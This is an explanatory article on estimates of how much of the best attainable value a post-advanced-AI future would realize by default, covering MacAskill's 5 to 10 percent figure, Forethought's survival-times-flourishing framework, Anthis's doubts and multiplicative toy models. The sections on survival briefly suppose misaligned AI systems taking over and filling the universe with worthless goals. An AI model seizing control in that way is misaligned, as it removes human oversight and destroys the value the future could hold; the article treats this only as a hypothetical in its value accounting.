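# Estimates of how much attainable value the future after advanced AI would realize by default

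## What the fraction measures

Humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still end up with a future far worse than it might have had. A few philosophers and researchers have tried to estimate what fraction of the best attainable value the long-run future will realize if no catastrophe cuts it short. The best-known estimate is 5 to 10 percent, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives in *Better Futures*, an essay series he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse.

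AI makes the question urgent because it could bring the decisive choices forward. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if AI drives an explosive industrial expansion, people could begin settling space within years or decades, and the first settlers would take essentially all the resources anyone will ever reach. How they used those resources would largely determine the fraction.

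The figure is partly an ordinary forecast, but its unit is unusual. A reader who does not know the unit will probably misread 5 percent as a miserable world.

### Measuring with gambles

Nobody has a natural unit for the goodness of a whole future. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore fix two outcomes and place everything else by reference to them. Extinction has the value 0. They mean by it an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, so a world that humans leave to worthwhile beings of another kind does not count. The best feasible future has the value 1. It is any future at least as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone far better informed than anyone is today. Reaching it would take something like one-in-ten-thousand luck. (Whether that percentile marks a stable point is a separate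 problem, which comes up later.)

Gambles fill the space between. Take some future X and compare two prospects. One is X for certain. The other is a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. When p is 1 the lottery is at least as good as X, and when p is 0 it is worse, provided X is better than extinction at all. At some p in between, the two prospects are exactly as good as each other, and that p is the value of X:

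v(X) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future worth 0.5 is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. For a future worth 0.05, the chances are 5% and 95%.

The method comes from expected utility theory and works only for moral views that satisfy that theory's conditions. Of any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good (completeness). Rankings must not be circular (transitivity). There must be a crossing point of the kind just described (continuity), and mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it (independence). If all four conditions hold, numbers can represent the ranking, and only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 fixes both. MacAskill concedes that completeness is a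 substantial assumption. The fraction is undefined for anyone who thinks that two very different civilizations may be incomparable, or who rejects the idea of impartial goodness.

On this scale, a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a eutopia, is worth more than 0.9. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value. Because the scale is defined by gambles, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 adds exactly as much value as a move from 0.45 to 0.55.

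Anyone who scores a wonderful-seeming future below 0.5 must accept that a 50/50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future is a better prospect than getting that wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and they spend most of their essay arguing for it. They also distinguish what a person should hope for from what a person may choose, so someone can rank the gamble higher and still think it very wrong to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

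The scale also extends below zero, since a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen asks whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, and discusses humanity's treatment of animals as one reason for doubt. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's series from the research organization Forethought, assumes that the average surviving future is better than extinction.

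Each set of scores is relative to one moral view. The best feasible future for someone who cares only about happiness may be a poor one for someone who cares about knowledge and friendship, so the two would compare the same world to different best futures. MacAskill often writes of the "correct" view, but he does not think the exercise requires objective moral facts. Readers who doubt such facts exist can instead use the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

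### Common-sense utopia at 0.8 and at 0.0001

Moorhouse and MacAskill test moral views on an imagined society they call common-sense utopia. About a hundred billion people live in it at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they like, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do nearly anything that does not harm others, and they have many cultures and communities to choose from. Science advances without putting the world at risk. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and non-biological minds suffer very little.

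In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill score this same society at 0.8 on two moral views and at 0.0001 on a third, because the views differ on how much better things could get.

A value of 0.8 for common-sense utopia means that it is as good as a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 20 percent chance of extinction. Common-sense utopia already has most of the attainable value, so risking it for the rest would be worse than keeping it if the chance of extinction were above 20 percent. It gets this score on views that cap value at a level a hundred billion happy people could nearly reach.

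If common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, a guarantee of it is no better than a one in ten thousand chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The value is this low on a view where value keeps growing with the resources used well, because a hundred billion people around one star would use almost none of the resources available to a civilization spread over billions of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer 0.0001 only as a stand-in for a very small positive number, and their argument implies a lower one. They write that, on such a view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly more valuable than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. That puts the value of common-sense utopia well below 0.00001.

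In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) draws the scale as a line and puts common-sense utopia, a free, peaceful and abundant society, near the bottom, close to a future that continues much like today's world. He counts only human lives in this comparison and assumes both futures last equally long. He suggests that the gain from the present to common-sense utopia may be small compared with the gain from there to the best future people could feasibly achieve.

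### The default share, F, and S times F

It is easy to run together three different numbers when talking about the chances of a good future.

One such fraction is the share of default futures that are mostly great. Default futures are the range of futures to expect without new, serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume survival and hold such efforts at today's level. They count only the efforts of people who want whatever is best and would change course on learning that something else was better, which excludes people devoted to a single cause regardless of what they learn. With those efforts held fixed, the share measures how easy a mostly great future is to reach without more of them. They call a moral view fussy if the share is very small on that view, say under 1 percent, and more easygoing the larger the share is.

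MacAskill's figure of 5 to 10 percent is for a different quantity, which he calls Flourishing, or F. F is the expected value of the future given survival, meaning the average value of the futures that could follow, weighted by their probability. It does not assume that deliberate effort stays at today's level. If people are likely to work out what a great future requires and then pursue it, F is higher, even if the target is narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to make them. A tiny default share therefore doesn't imply that F is close to zero.

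F also accounts for ways the pursuit of a great future can fail. One is value drift, a change in a society's prevailing values that nobody chose or would endorse. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that values could drift until they lose their connection to human values and become worthless.

Lock-in is an early arrangement that fixes values or institutions for a very long time. The first generation able to do this might make its unexamined opinions permanent, and later generations who knew better could not change them.

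F is an average, so very different distributions of outcomes can produce the same F. An F of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, in which case none is mostly great, or that there is a one in ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine in ten chance of a worthless one. But if no surviving future is worse than extinction, the chance of a mostly-great one cannot exceed twice F, because each such future is worth more than 0.5. Under that assumption, MacAskill's estimate implies at most a 10 to 20 percent chance of a mostly-great future, given survival.

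The remaining number, S × F, gives the value of the future with the risk of catastrophe included, whereas F alone assumes survival. S, or Surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. MacAskill gives the example of an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, which are close to his own views and multiply to 0.08.

Forethought derives the product S × F by splitting the expected value of the future into two parts, one where civilization survives to 2100 and one where it doesn't. The second part is roughly zero by definition, so it drops out. Civilization might also survive this century and die in a later one, but Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the odds of that, and divides them out. Strictly, F is therefore the value of a future in which civilization also lasts for a very long time after 2100, perhaps a billion years, and S × F is proportional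 to the expected value of the future, not equal to it. If the chance of lasting that long were one half, a product of 0.08 would correspond to an expected value of 0.04, but the ranking of different courses of action would not change.

These invented figures show how the quantities differ. Suppose 1 in 100 surviving futures would be mostly great if people pursued what is best no harder than they do today. Suppose also that people will in fact try harder, so that 8 in 100 surviving futures reach the full value of 1 and the other 92 average 0.02. The default share is then 1 percent, while F is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.1. If S is 0.8, S × F is about 0.08.

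### Where failure to survive ends and a poor future begins

S is the chance that, by 2100, nothing has essentially guaranteed a future of near-zero value. Forethought counts a future as near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero (between −0.001 and 0.001). It uses a range because, on many moral views, a world that misaligned AI systems have taken over would have some positive or negative value, and an exact zero would be a coincidence. If S used exact zero instead, preventing an AI takeover would count almost entirely as work on F, and S would no longer track what people usually mean by an existential catastrophe.

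An AI takeover may or may not count as survival, depending on the value of the future it produces. If the systems in control have no experiences and fill the reachable universe with paperclips, the future is worth about zero, and humanity has not survived in the sense that S measures. If the systems instead build a civilization worth 0.02, perhaps because some of what they value is worth valuing, the future counts as survival and lowers F.

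A takeover can also fall below the band. Forethought measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and worthless machines spreading through space might crowd out aliens who would have used the same resources well. The difference would then be clearly negative, and the definition, read literally, would also count this as survival. Forethought rejects that reading because it defeats the purpose of the distinction. For such comparisons, it proposes setting zero at the value of a takeover by non-sentient AI systems with a worthless goal.

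The word "survival" also misleads in the other direction. On the view that puts common-sense utopia at 0.0001, it falls inside the band. If some arrangement made by 2100 guaranteed this utopia and ruled out anything better, a future with a hundred billion free and happy people would count under the definition as a failure to survive, just as extinction would.

Moorhouse has warned against taking a small fraction to mean a bleak future. During a week of discussion of the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*), a reader argued that future people will differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral in value. Moorhouse replied, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that there is a "missing mood" in scoring futures as fractions of the best. He wrote that a very small fraction wrongly suggests somewhere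 barren and hollow, when even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Common-sense utopia, he added, would still be wildly better than the world today, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

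## The published estimates, put on one scale

### How MacAskill's figure changed

MacAskill's estimate of F is at least five times what it was in 2022. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, published that year, he put the average worth of a future in which humanity survives at "less than 1% of what it might be". The quoted wording is from *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, released on 3 August 2025. According to the essay, some of its arguments moved him close to 10 percent, and after analysing them in more depth he came down a little, to 5 to 10 percent.

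MacAskill moved up from near zero because he thinks people may steer towards a mostly-great future, most plausibly if a minority who want whatever is best bargain with everyone else. He also thinks threats and concentrated power could spoil those bargains. Presumably that is why he did not stay at 10 percent, though he does not single out a reason in the essay.

The revision looks much smaller when measured by the value lost. If F is under 1 percent, a surviving civilization loses more than 99 percent of the attainable value on average, compared with 90 to 95 percent if F is 5 to 10 percent. MacAskill dropped the extreme view that F is close to zero, but he still thinks far more value is at stake in how well a surviving civilization does than in whether it survives.

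The 2022 and 2025 figures may not use the same denominator. The 2022 phrase "what it might be" does not fix a maximum, whereas the 2025 series measures everything against the future at the 99.99th percentile. If the best physically possible future were five times as good as that one, a future worth 10 percent on the 2025 scale would be worth only 2 percent of the physical maximum. MacAskill attributes his revision to arguments, so a change of denominator probably explains little of it. The exact size of the revision is unknown because "less than 1%" is only an upper bound.

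### One percent, 5 percent or 50 percent

The supplement to the series, which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, has a much wider spread. It lists "a reasonable range of estimates for S and F", pairing an F of 0.5 with an S of 0.65, an F of 0.05 with an S of 0.95, and an F of 0.01 with an S of 0.99.

F varies fiftyfold across these pairs. The product S × F varies a little less, from about 0.33 down to about 0.01, because S rises as F falls. Forethought uses the pairs to compare the size of two problems, poor futures and not surviving, and they range from estimates that make the problems nearly equal to estimates that make them very unequal. The rise in S as F falls is therefore not a prediction that safer worlds turn out worse.

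Forethought's comparison also gives a rough check on MacAskill's own number. It asks how much value people would gain by cutting the shortfall in F by 1 percent, and divides that by the gain from cutting the shortfall in S by 1 percent. Since the expected value of the future is proportional to S × F, the ratio is

[S × (1 − F)] ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

The ratio is about 1.9, 361 and 9,801 for the three pairs. Forethought leans towards the higher end and, allowing for uncertainty, settles on a ratio of the order of 100. A ratio of 100 requires a chance of survival, S, of about 0.84 if F is 0.05, and about 0.92 if F is 0.1. Forethought's ratio therefore fits an F of 5 to 10 percent as long as S is in or near that range.

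An F of 0.5 would differ greatly from MacAskill's forecast. It would put the average surviving future at the threshold for a mostly-great one. Forethought treats that as a reasonable view but does not hold it.

The supplement's other pair, an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, is illustrative. Forethought calls these numbers reasonable, or even conservative, since a lower F would strengthen its argument.

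### What the estimates are conditional on

Two people can agree about every possible future and still report different values of F, because "given survival" can mean several things.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 5 of them humanity dies out. In 15, people or machines live on, but an early arrangement has fixed the value of the future at about zero. The remaining 80 have an average value of 0.1. Forethought's definition counts only those 80 as survival, so F is 0.1. If survival instead means that people or machines live on, the average covers 95 futures and is 0.084. The gap grows with the number of worthless futures. With 50 worthless futures and 45 that average 0.1, F would still be 0.1 on Forethought's definition, but the average under the broader definition would fall to 0.047.

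This matters most for people who expect misaligned AI to take over and do nothing worthwhile with the universe. Under Forethought's definition, their pessimism lowers S and may not change F. If they instead count such takeovers as survival, they will report a low F, even if they agree with MacAskill about what happens without a takeover.

Survival is also evidence about what kind of world survived. In an illustration from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has an F of 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe, while the badly run one has an F of 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Forethought averages the two values of F to get an overall expectation of 10 percent.

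Now count 100 such worlds, half of each kind. Of the 50 well-run worlds 49 survive, and of the 50 badly run worlds 31 do. The average value of the 80 survivors is

(49 × 0.19 + 31 × 0.01) ÷ 80 ≈ 0.12

So F, conditional on survival, is about 12 percent. The 10 percent is an average taken before anyone knows whether the world survives. The difference is small here, but it would grow if good management and survival were more strongly correlated.

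#### Aliens

Forethought counts only the difference that life from Earth makes, so it subtracts the value that aliens would otherwise have created in the same galaxies.

Let f be the expected value of the future before anyone considers aliens, and f\* the value of the best feasible future on the same basis. Let A be the share of Earth's potential resources that aliens would, in expectation, have used in its absence. Forethought supposes that two civilizations that meet split the contested resources evenly, that both use them equally well in expectation, and that value is proportional to resources. Earth's descendants then displace alien activity worth fA/2. Subtracting this from both the expected future and the best one gives

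F = (f − fA/2) ÷ (f\* − fA/2)

Subtracting the same amount from the numerator and the larger denominator lowers the fraction. If f is 0.1 and f\* is 1, F drops from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent when A is 0.5, and to about 5.3 percent when A is 1. These values of A are only illustrative, although Forethought thinks there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

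The correction could move an estimate from the top of MacAskill's 5 to 10 percent range to the middle or nearly to the bottom. He does not mention the correction when he states the range, so readers cannot tell whether the range already includes it.

#### Whether people can come to agree

F also averages over different possibilities about morality. Forethought compares what a person could achieve in two scenarios. In the first, reflection brings a reasonably high share of humans, aliens and AIs to the correct moral view and moves them to act on it, and Forethought supposes an F of 10 percent. In the second, almost no beings with different preferences ever converge, and Forethought supposes that the future is on course for one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if the reader held all the power in the world.

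Both numbers are suppositions, and we can't infer MacAskill's own credences from them, but they show how his estimate could arise. If F is 10 percent under broad convergence and practically zero otherwise, a 50 percent chance of broad convergence gives an average F of 5 percent, and certainty of broad convergence gives 10 percent.

The simple average assumes that the stakes are equal in both scenarios. MacAskill doubts that this holds for his own values. If there is no convergence, he expects that reflection would leave him with values closer to today's common sense, and that he would then care less about what happens on a cosmic scale. Giving the no-convergence scenario less weight would bring the average closer to 10 percent.

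### Is the average future better than extinction?

Forethought's range contains no negative numbers, and the supplement assumes that F is positive. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, treats that as an open question. He asks about the expected value of human expansion, meaning that humanity survives and colonizes space.

He lists arguments for and against a good future and scores each by how strongly it supports (positive) or counts against (negative) the view that human expansion has positive expected value. He then combines the scores in several ways, using his own numbers and other people's. The total is highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive.

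These figures describe how often different ways of adding up the scores lead to a given verdict, so the 30 percent is not the probability of a terrible future. The way of adding up can matter as much as the scores. Suppose three arguments score +3, +3 and −5. Simple addition gives +1, which is mildly encouraging. But if each extra point means that an argument is ten times as strong, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 − 100,000 = −98,000, and the negative argument far outweighs the other two.

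Anthis's reasons for optimism include the decline of violence, oppression, disease and poverty, especially since the Enlightenment. As technology improves, people shape more of the universe on purpose, and they seem to want good things more often than bad ones. Evolution can favour altruists, particularly those who care about later generations. Beings capable of happiness and suffering may also be able to look after themselves, for example by leaving a situation that harms them.

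Each of these points has a pessimistic counterpart. Humans have long been cruel to people and animals, and they also want power, status and novelty, often at others' expense. Evolution seems to produce more suffering than happiness in wild animals. Anthis thinks that many future minds may be small, strange and politically powerless, perhaps controlled by whoever created them. Past moral progress mostly benefited a narrower range of beings, so it is weak evidence of how such minds would fare.

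Some evidence supports both sides. Factory farming suggests that the worst harms are unintended, because animals suffer as a side effect of people's wish for cheap food. But it also suggests the reverse, because people could end it and choose not to. Anthis tries to avoid counting such evidence twice by dividing it among the arguments it bears on. He still advises readers to take all estimates of this kind with "golf balls of salt".

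He treats one unit of bad as exactly offsetting one unit of good and counts creating a happy life as a benefit like any other, so his doubts do not depend on giving suffering extra moral weight. Taking other people's views into account as well, he concludes only that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive.

Anthis doesn't measure his verdict against the best feasible future, so nobody can convert it into a fraction. "Weakly positive" might mean a thousandth of that future's value or a twentieth. A twentieth is 5 percent, which is the bottom of MacAskill's range and an enormous amount of good by any ordinary standard. Anthis and MacAskill may therefore disagree less about the hopeful cases than their language suggests. They clearly disagree about the sign, since about 70 percent of Anthis's totals are negative and MacAskill's F is above zero.

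In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for the claim in the title. They take a consequentialist and welfarist view, on which only outcomes matter and only the well-being of individuals makes an outcome good or bad. They grant that a future with humanity could be worse than one without it.

Their claim concerns the futures that people would gain by preventing extinction, which may differ from surviving futures in general. In the example of well-run and badly run worlds, 20 out of 100 worlds suffer a catastrophe, and 19 of those 20 are badly run. If all 20 catastrophes were prevented, the rescued futures would have an average value of about 0.019, compared with 0.12 for the 80 worlds that survived unaided. Showing that rescued futures are worth more than nothing would not determine the size of F. But if rescued futures tend to be worse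 than the rest, as Forethought expects, showing that they have positive value would make a negative F hard to believe.

### From kinds of outcome to a single fraction

A forecaster may find it easier to put probabilities on a few broad kinds of outcome than to estimate an average. Turning such a forecast into a fraction requires giving each kind a value on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Here is an invented forecast with five kinds of outcome.

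| Kind of outcome | Probability | Assigned value | Probability × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near-best | 4% | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Happy and free, far from the best | 16% | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Somewhat better than nothing | 40% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Extinct or otherwise worth nothing | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Worse than nothing | 10% | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.053 |

The total of 0.053 includes the 30 percent of futures in which humanity fails to survive, which are worth nothing. S is therefore 0.7, and F is 0.053 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.076. More than two thirds of the total comes from the 4 percent chance of a near-best outcome.

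Even if every probability stays the same, F depends on how much value a moral view assigns to a happy and free society. On an easygoing view, that society might be worth 0.5 instead of 0.10, which raises F from about 0.08 to 0.17. On a fussier view, it might be worth only 0.002, which lowers F to about 0.05. Reducing this value further cannot lower F much more, because the small chance of a near-best future still contributes to F.

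The value of the bad outcomes matters more. Setting it at −0.5 instead of −0.05 lowers F to about 0.01. At −1, which means a bad future is as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it, F is about −0.06. F changes sign at −0.58, so two people who accept every probability in the table could still disagree about whether the average surviving future is better than extinction.

Estimating F from the probabilities of broad outcomes therefore also requires assigning a value to each outcome. Labels such as "utopia" and "dystopia" are not enough, since a utopia might be worth almost 1 on one moral view and almost 0 on another. The forecaster also can't ignore unlikely outcomes. In this example, cutting the chance of a near-best future from 4% to 2% and moving the difference to the outcomes worth 0.01 would lower F by about a third.

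### The estimates side by side

| Author | Date | Condition | Estimate | Assumed view of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, as Forethought reports him | 2022 | Survival | Under 1% of what the future might be | Not stated in the 2025 account |
| MacAskill, as Forethought reports him | After the 2022 book, before the final 2025 figure | Survival | Close to 10% | Not stated for this figure |
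| MacAskill, in Forethought's essay | August 2025 | Survival | 5–10% | High uncertainty among moral views |
| Forethought, range | August 2025 | Survival this century and long afterwards | 1%, 5% or 50% | Expected-value reasoning, with F assumed positive |
| Forethought, illustration | August 2025 | Survival this century and long afterwards | 10% | Expected-value reasoning, with F assumed positive |
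| Anthis | June 2022 | Human survival and colonization of space | Highly negative in about 30% of totals, weakly negative in 40%, weakly positive in 30% | Equal weight for good and bad, and new happy lives count |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | 2018 | Lower risk of extinction | Positive in expectation | Consequentialist and welfarist |

MacAskill's 5 to 10 percent and Forethought's range can be compared directly because they belong to the same series and use the same scale. But MacAskill contributed to both, so their overlap is not independent confirmation. His 2022 figure shows which way his view has moved. Anthis can be compared with the others only on whether the expected value is positive or negative, and even there Brauner and Grosse-Holz are answering a slightly different question. The illustrative 10 percent is not a separate estimate, and including it alongside MacAskill's range would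 count much the same opinion twice.

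## How a single flaw can lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a rich, free society whose members are happy with it could miss most of the attainable value, because it could make a serious moral mistake without noticing. So MacAskill's low figure for F does not depend on expecting poverty, war or tyranny.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished prisoners cruelly, and that often not even the victims saw these practices as wrong. They think societies today also do serious wrong, and that people with very different moral views should agree. An opponent of abortion would point to over 70 million deaths a year, a cosmopolitan to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and anyone who cares about animals to the tens of billions kept in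 misery on farms.

History shows that grave moral mistakes are common, but greater wealth might end many of them. For example, cheap meat grown without animals could end factory farming even if no one's values changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for mistakes that people could still make when everyone has most of what they want.

### Four choices without a safe option

One such choice is how many people there should be. Suppose a society can have 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each (the units are invented). On the total view, value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is five times as valuable, and choosing the smaller one loses 80 percent of the value. On a critical-level view, each life adds its wellbeing minus some positive threshold, so lives below the threshold reduce the total. With a threshold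 of 10, the small population scores 900 billion and the large one scores minus 5 trillion, which is worse than having nobody. Neither society would seem like a failure to its own members, since people in the small one would not miss those who never existed and people in the large one would be glad to be alive.

Digital minds could far outnumber biological ones. If the law treats them as property, as it treats software today, their owners may give them much worse lives than they could have had. On some moral views, it is also wrong to own such a being even if it enjoys its work, or every deletion counts as a death. Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, would avoid those wrongs. But they can multiply quickly and might soon hold most of the votes, which could lose almost all of the future's value on a view that gives special importance to human values.

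Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, while preference theorists think what matters is getting what one wants. The dispute makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people on all three accounts. It would matter a great deal for a civilization that could design minds. If such a civilization filled its territory with minds that lived in constant bliss but never learned anything or made a friend, the result might be close to ideal for a hedonist and nearly worthless for an objective-list theorist. A hedonist would see a civilization full of friendship and achievement as a huge waste of resources that could have supported more bliss.

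The first settlers of space will have to decide how to divide it. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few of the most aggressive claimants could end up with nearly everything. Giving everyone alive an equal share would avoid that, but many owners might squander their shares or use them to do harm, especially if they had little chance to trade. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, would want most of the cosmos left empty, which would be a catastrophe in the view of anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock.

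Moorhouse and MacAskill add many shorter examples. A liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might fill the universe with identical happy lives when variety matters, tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, or allow inequality that is bad in itself. More exotic examples include mishandling infinite value, ignoring the possibility that the world is a simulation, and failing at acausal trade (bargaining with civilizations it can never contact, by working out what they would agree to).

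They also worry that future people may care less about later years than earlier ones. Suppose people discount each year after 2100 by 2 percent, and can improve the next year by one unit at the cost of half a unit in every year from 2300 until a million years have passed. Discounting shrinks the total loss to about 0.4 units, so they accept, although the undiscounted loss is about 500,000 units. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250. At 2 percent, that loss comes to about 1.2 units, so the discounters would just refuse.)

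Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that few of these choices are safe on most reasonable moral views, though they don't claim to know the right answers. How much value a wrong choice would lose depends on which view is correct, and the loss could be smaller on some views, especially those with a ceiling on value.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so that one very low score could remove most of the value. A society that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good health, money and close relationships but also severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of the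 median person than to that of people with the best lives.

Their toy model draws each of n factors independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each factor averages one half. Because the factors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

mean value = (1/2)ⁿ

Each factor scores 0.5 on average, so every extra factor halves the mean overall score. For five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill report a mean of about 0.03, with three quarters of futures scoring below 0.034 and a 99.9th percentile of about 0.48.

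The table converts these scores to fractions of the best feasible future by dividing them by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 for five factors. This makes the mean 4.9 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill also use the 99.99th percentile in their definition of the best feasible future, but here they apply the term to the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, which would make the mean 6.5 percent.

| Number of factors | Mean | 99.99th percentile | Mean as a fraction of the best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
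|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.79 | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.08% |

With four or five factors, the model gives a result close to MacAskill's 5 to 10 percent. He does not derive his range from this model, though, and F also depends on whether people would find and correct the flaws.

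The estimate depends largely on how many independent factors one assumes, and nobody knows how to count them. The treatment of digital minds could be one factor, or it could be three (ownership, voting and deletion). In this model, splitting one factor into three divides the mean by four, even though nothing about the world has changed.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical blog post, extends the model to hundreds of factors and concludes that the average future could be something like 10⁻²⁰ as good as a near-best one. About 66 factors would produce that fraction if futures are measured against a perfect score of 1. But the fraction never gets close to that low when they are measured against the 99.99th percentile. It falls to about 0.08 percent at around 35 factors and then rises, because with many factors the mean comes mostly from futures even rarer than one in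 ten thousand. At around 120 factors, the average future is worth more than the "best feasible" one. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, wondered whether anything important happens in the top 0.01 percent of futures. If there are very many independent factors, nearly everything important happens there, and the scale is no longer useful.

The same blog post objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. If just one of the five factors ranged evenly from −0.5 to 1, the fraction would fall from 4.9 percent to about 2.5 percent. If it ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the average future would be worth nothing.

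### If the factors are not independent

Moral mistakes may have the same causes. A society that reasons carefully might get most of these questions right, and one under a fanatical dictator might get most of them wrong. In the extreme case, all five factors take the same value u, and their product is u⁵. If u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the mean of the product is 1/6. The 99.99th percentile is almost exactly 1, so the mean is about 17 percent of it, compared with 4.9 percent for independent factors.

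A less extreme case gives even odds that the five factors share one value or vary independently. The correlation between any two factors is then one half. The mean is

½ × 0.167 + ½ × 0.031 ≈ 0.099

and the fraction is about 10 percent. A moderate correlation thus doubles the estimate without making any single factor better on average. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill accepts that people could act to improve all the factors together, in a correlated way. Whether they would is uncertain, since a society could be good at ethical reasoning and still be unable to settle population ethics.

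A high score on one factor might also make up for a low score on another. If the value of the future were the average of the five scores instead of their product, the mean would be 0.5 and the fraction about 55 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. Someone who thinks enough happiness could make up for the sameness should reject multiplication, at least for that pair of factors. Multiplication is more plausible when the other factors matter only if one is present, as with a vast civilization made up entirely of machines that feel nothing.

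Abundance could push some factors towards 1. If it guaranteed a score of at least 0.5 on each of the five factors, the fraction would rise to about 29 percent. A minimum of 0.5 is easy to believe for health and material comfort, but harder for the four choices described above, which Moorhouse and MacAskill picked because wealth does not settle them.

### Value per unit of resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill give another argument for their conclusion that doesn't rely on counting flaws. It assumes that value grows in proportion to the resources used well. Each region of space then adds its value separately, so the best plan is to copy the arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of resources everywhere. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it is far better than almost anything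 else people are likely to choose, a civilization that fills the galaxies with merely good lives will get only a small part of the attainable value.

A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme values turn up much more often than they would in a bell curve. If value per unit of resources is distributed this way, a small share of resources can account for most of the value. For example, a civilization that devotes 10 percent of its resources to the best use and the rest to uses one hundredth as efficient would get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109 of the maximum, almost all of it from that 10 percent.

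The fat tails found in wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes are weak evidence about the value of possible minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that most possible uses of resources are worth practically nothing. But people will not choose among those uses at random. They also suggest that the tail will be fat if the value of an arrangement is a product of many dimensions. This relies on the multiplicative model, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

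The more direct evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said much the same about a few seconds of bliss connected with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating, but they also cite a survey.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tested whether human pleasure and pain span at least a hundredfold range of intensity. In 2019 they recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 97 responses after discarding 13 that looked automated or careless. For both pleasure and pain, respondents estimated how many times more intense their most intense experience was than their second most intense. The median answer was 2 for each. In simulations, a fat-tailed distribution of experiences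 matched the answers on pleasure better than a bell curve did.

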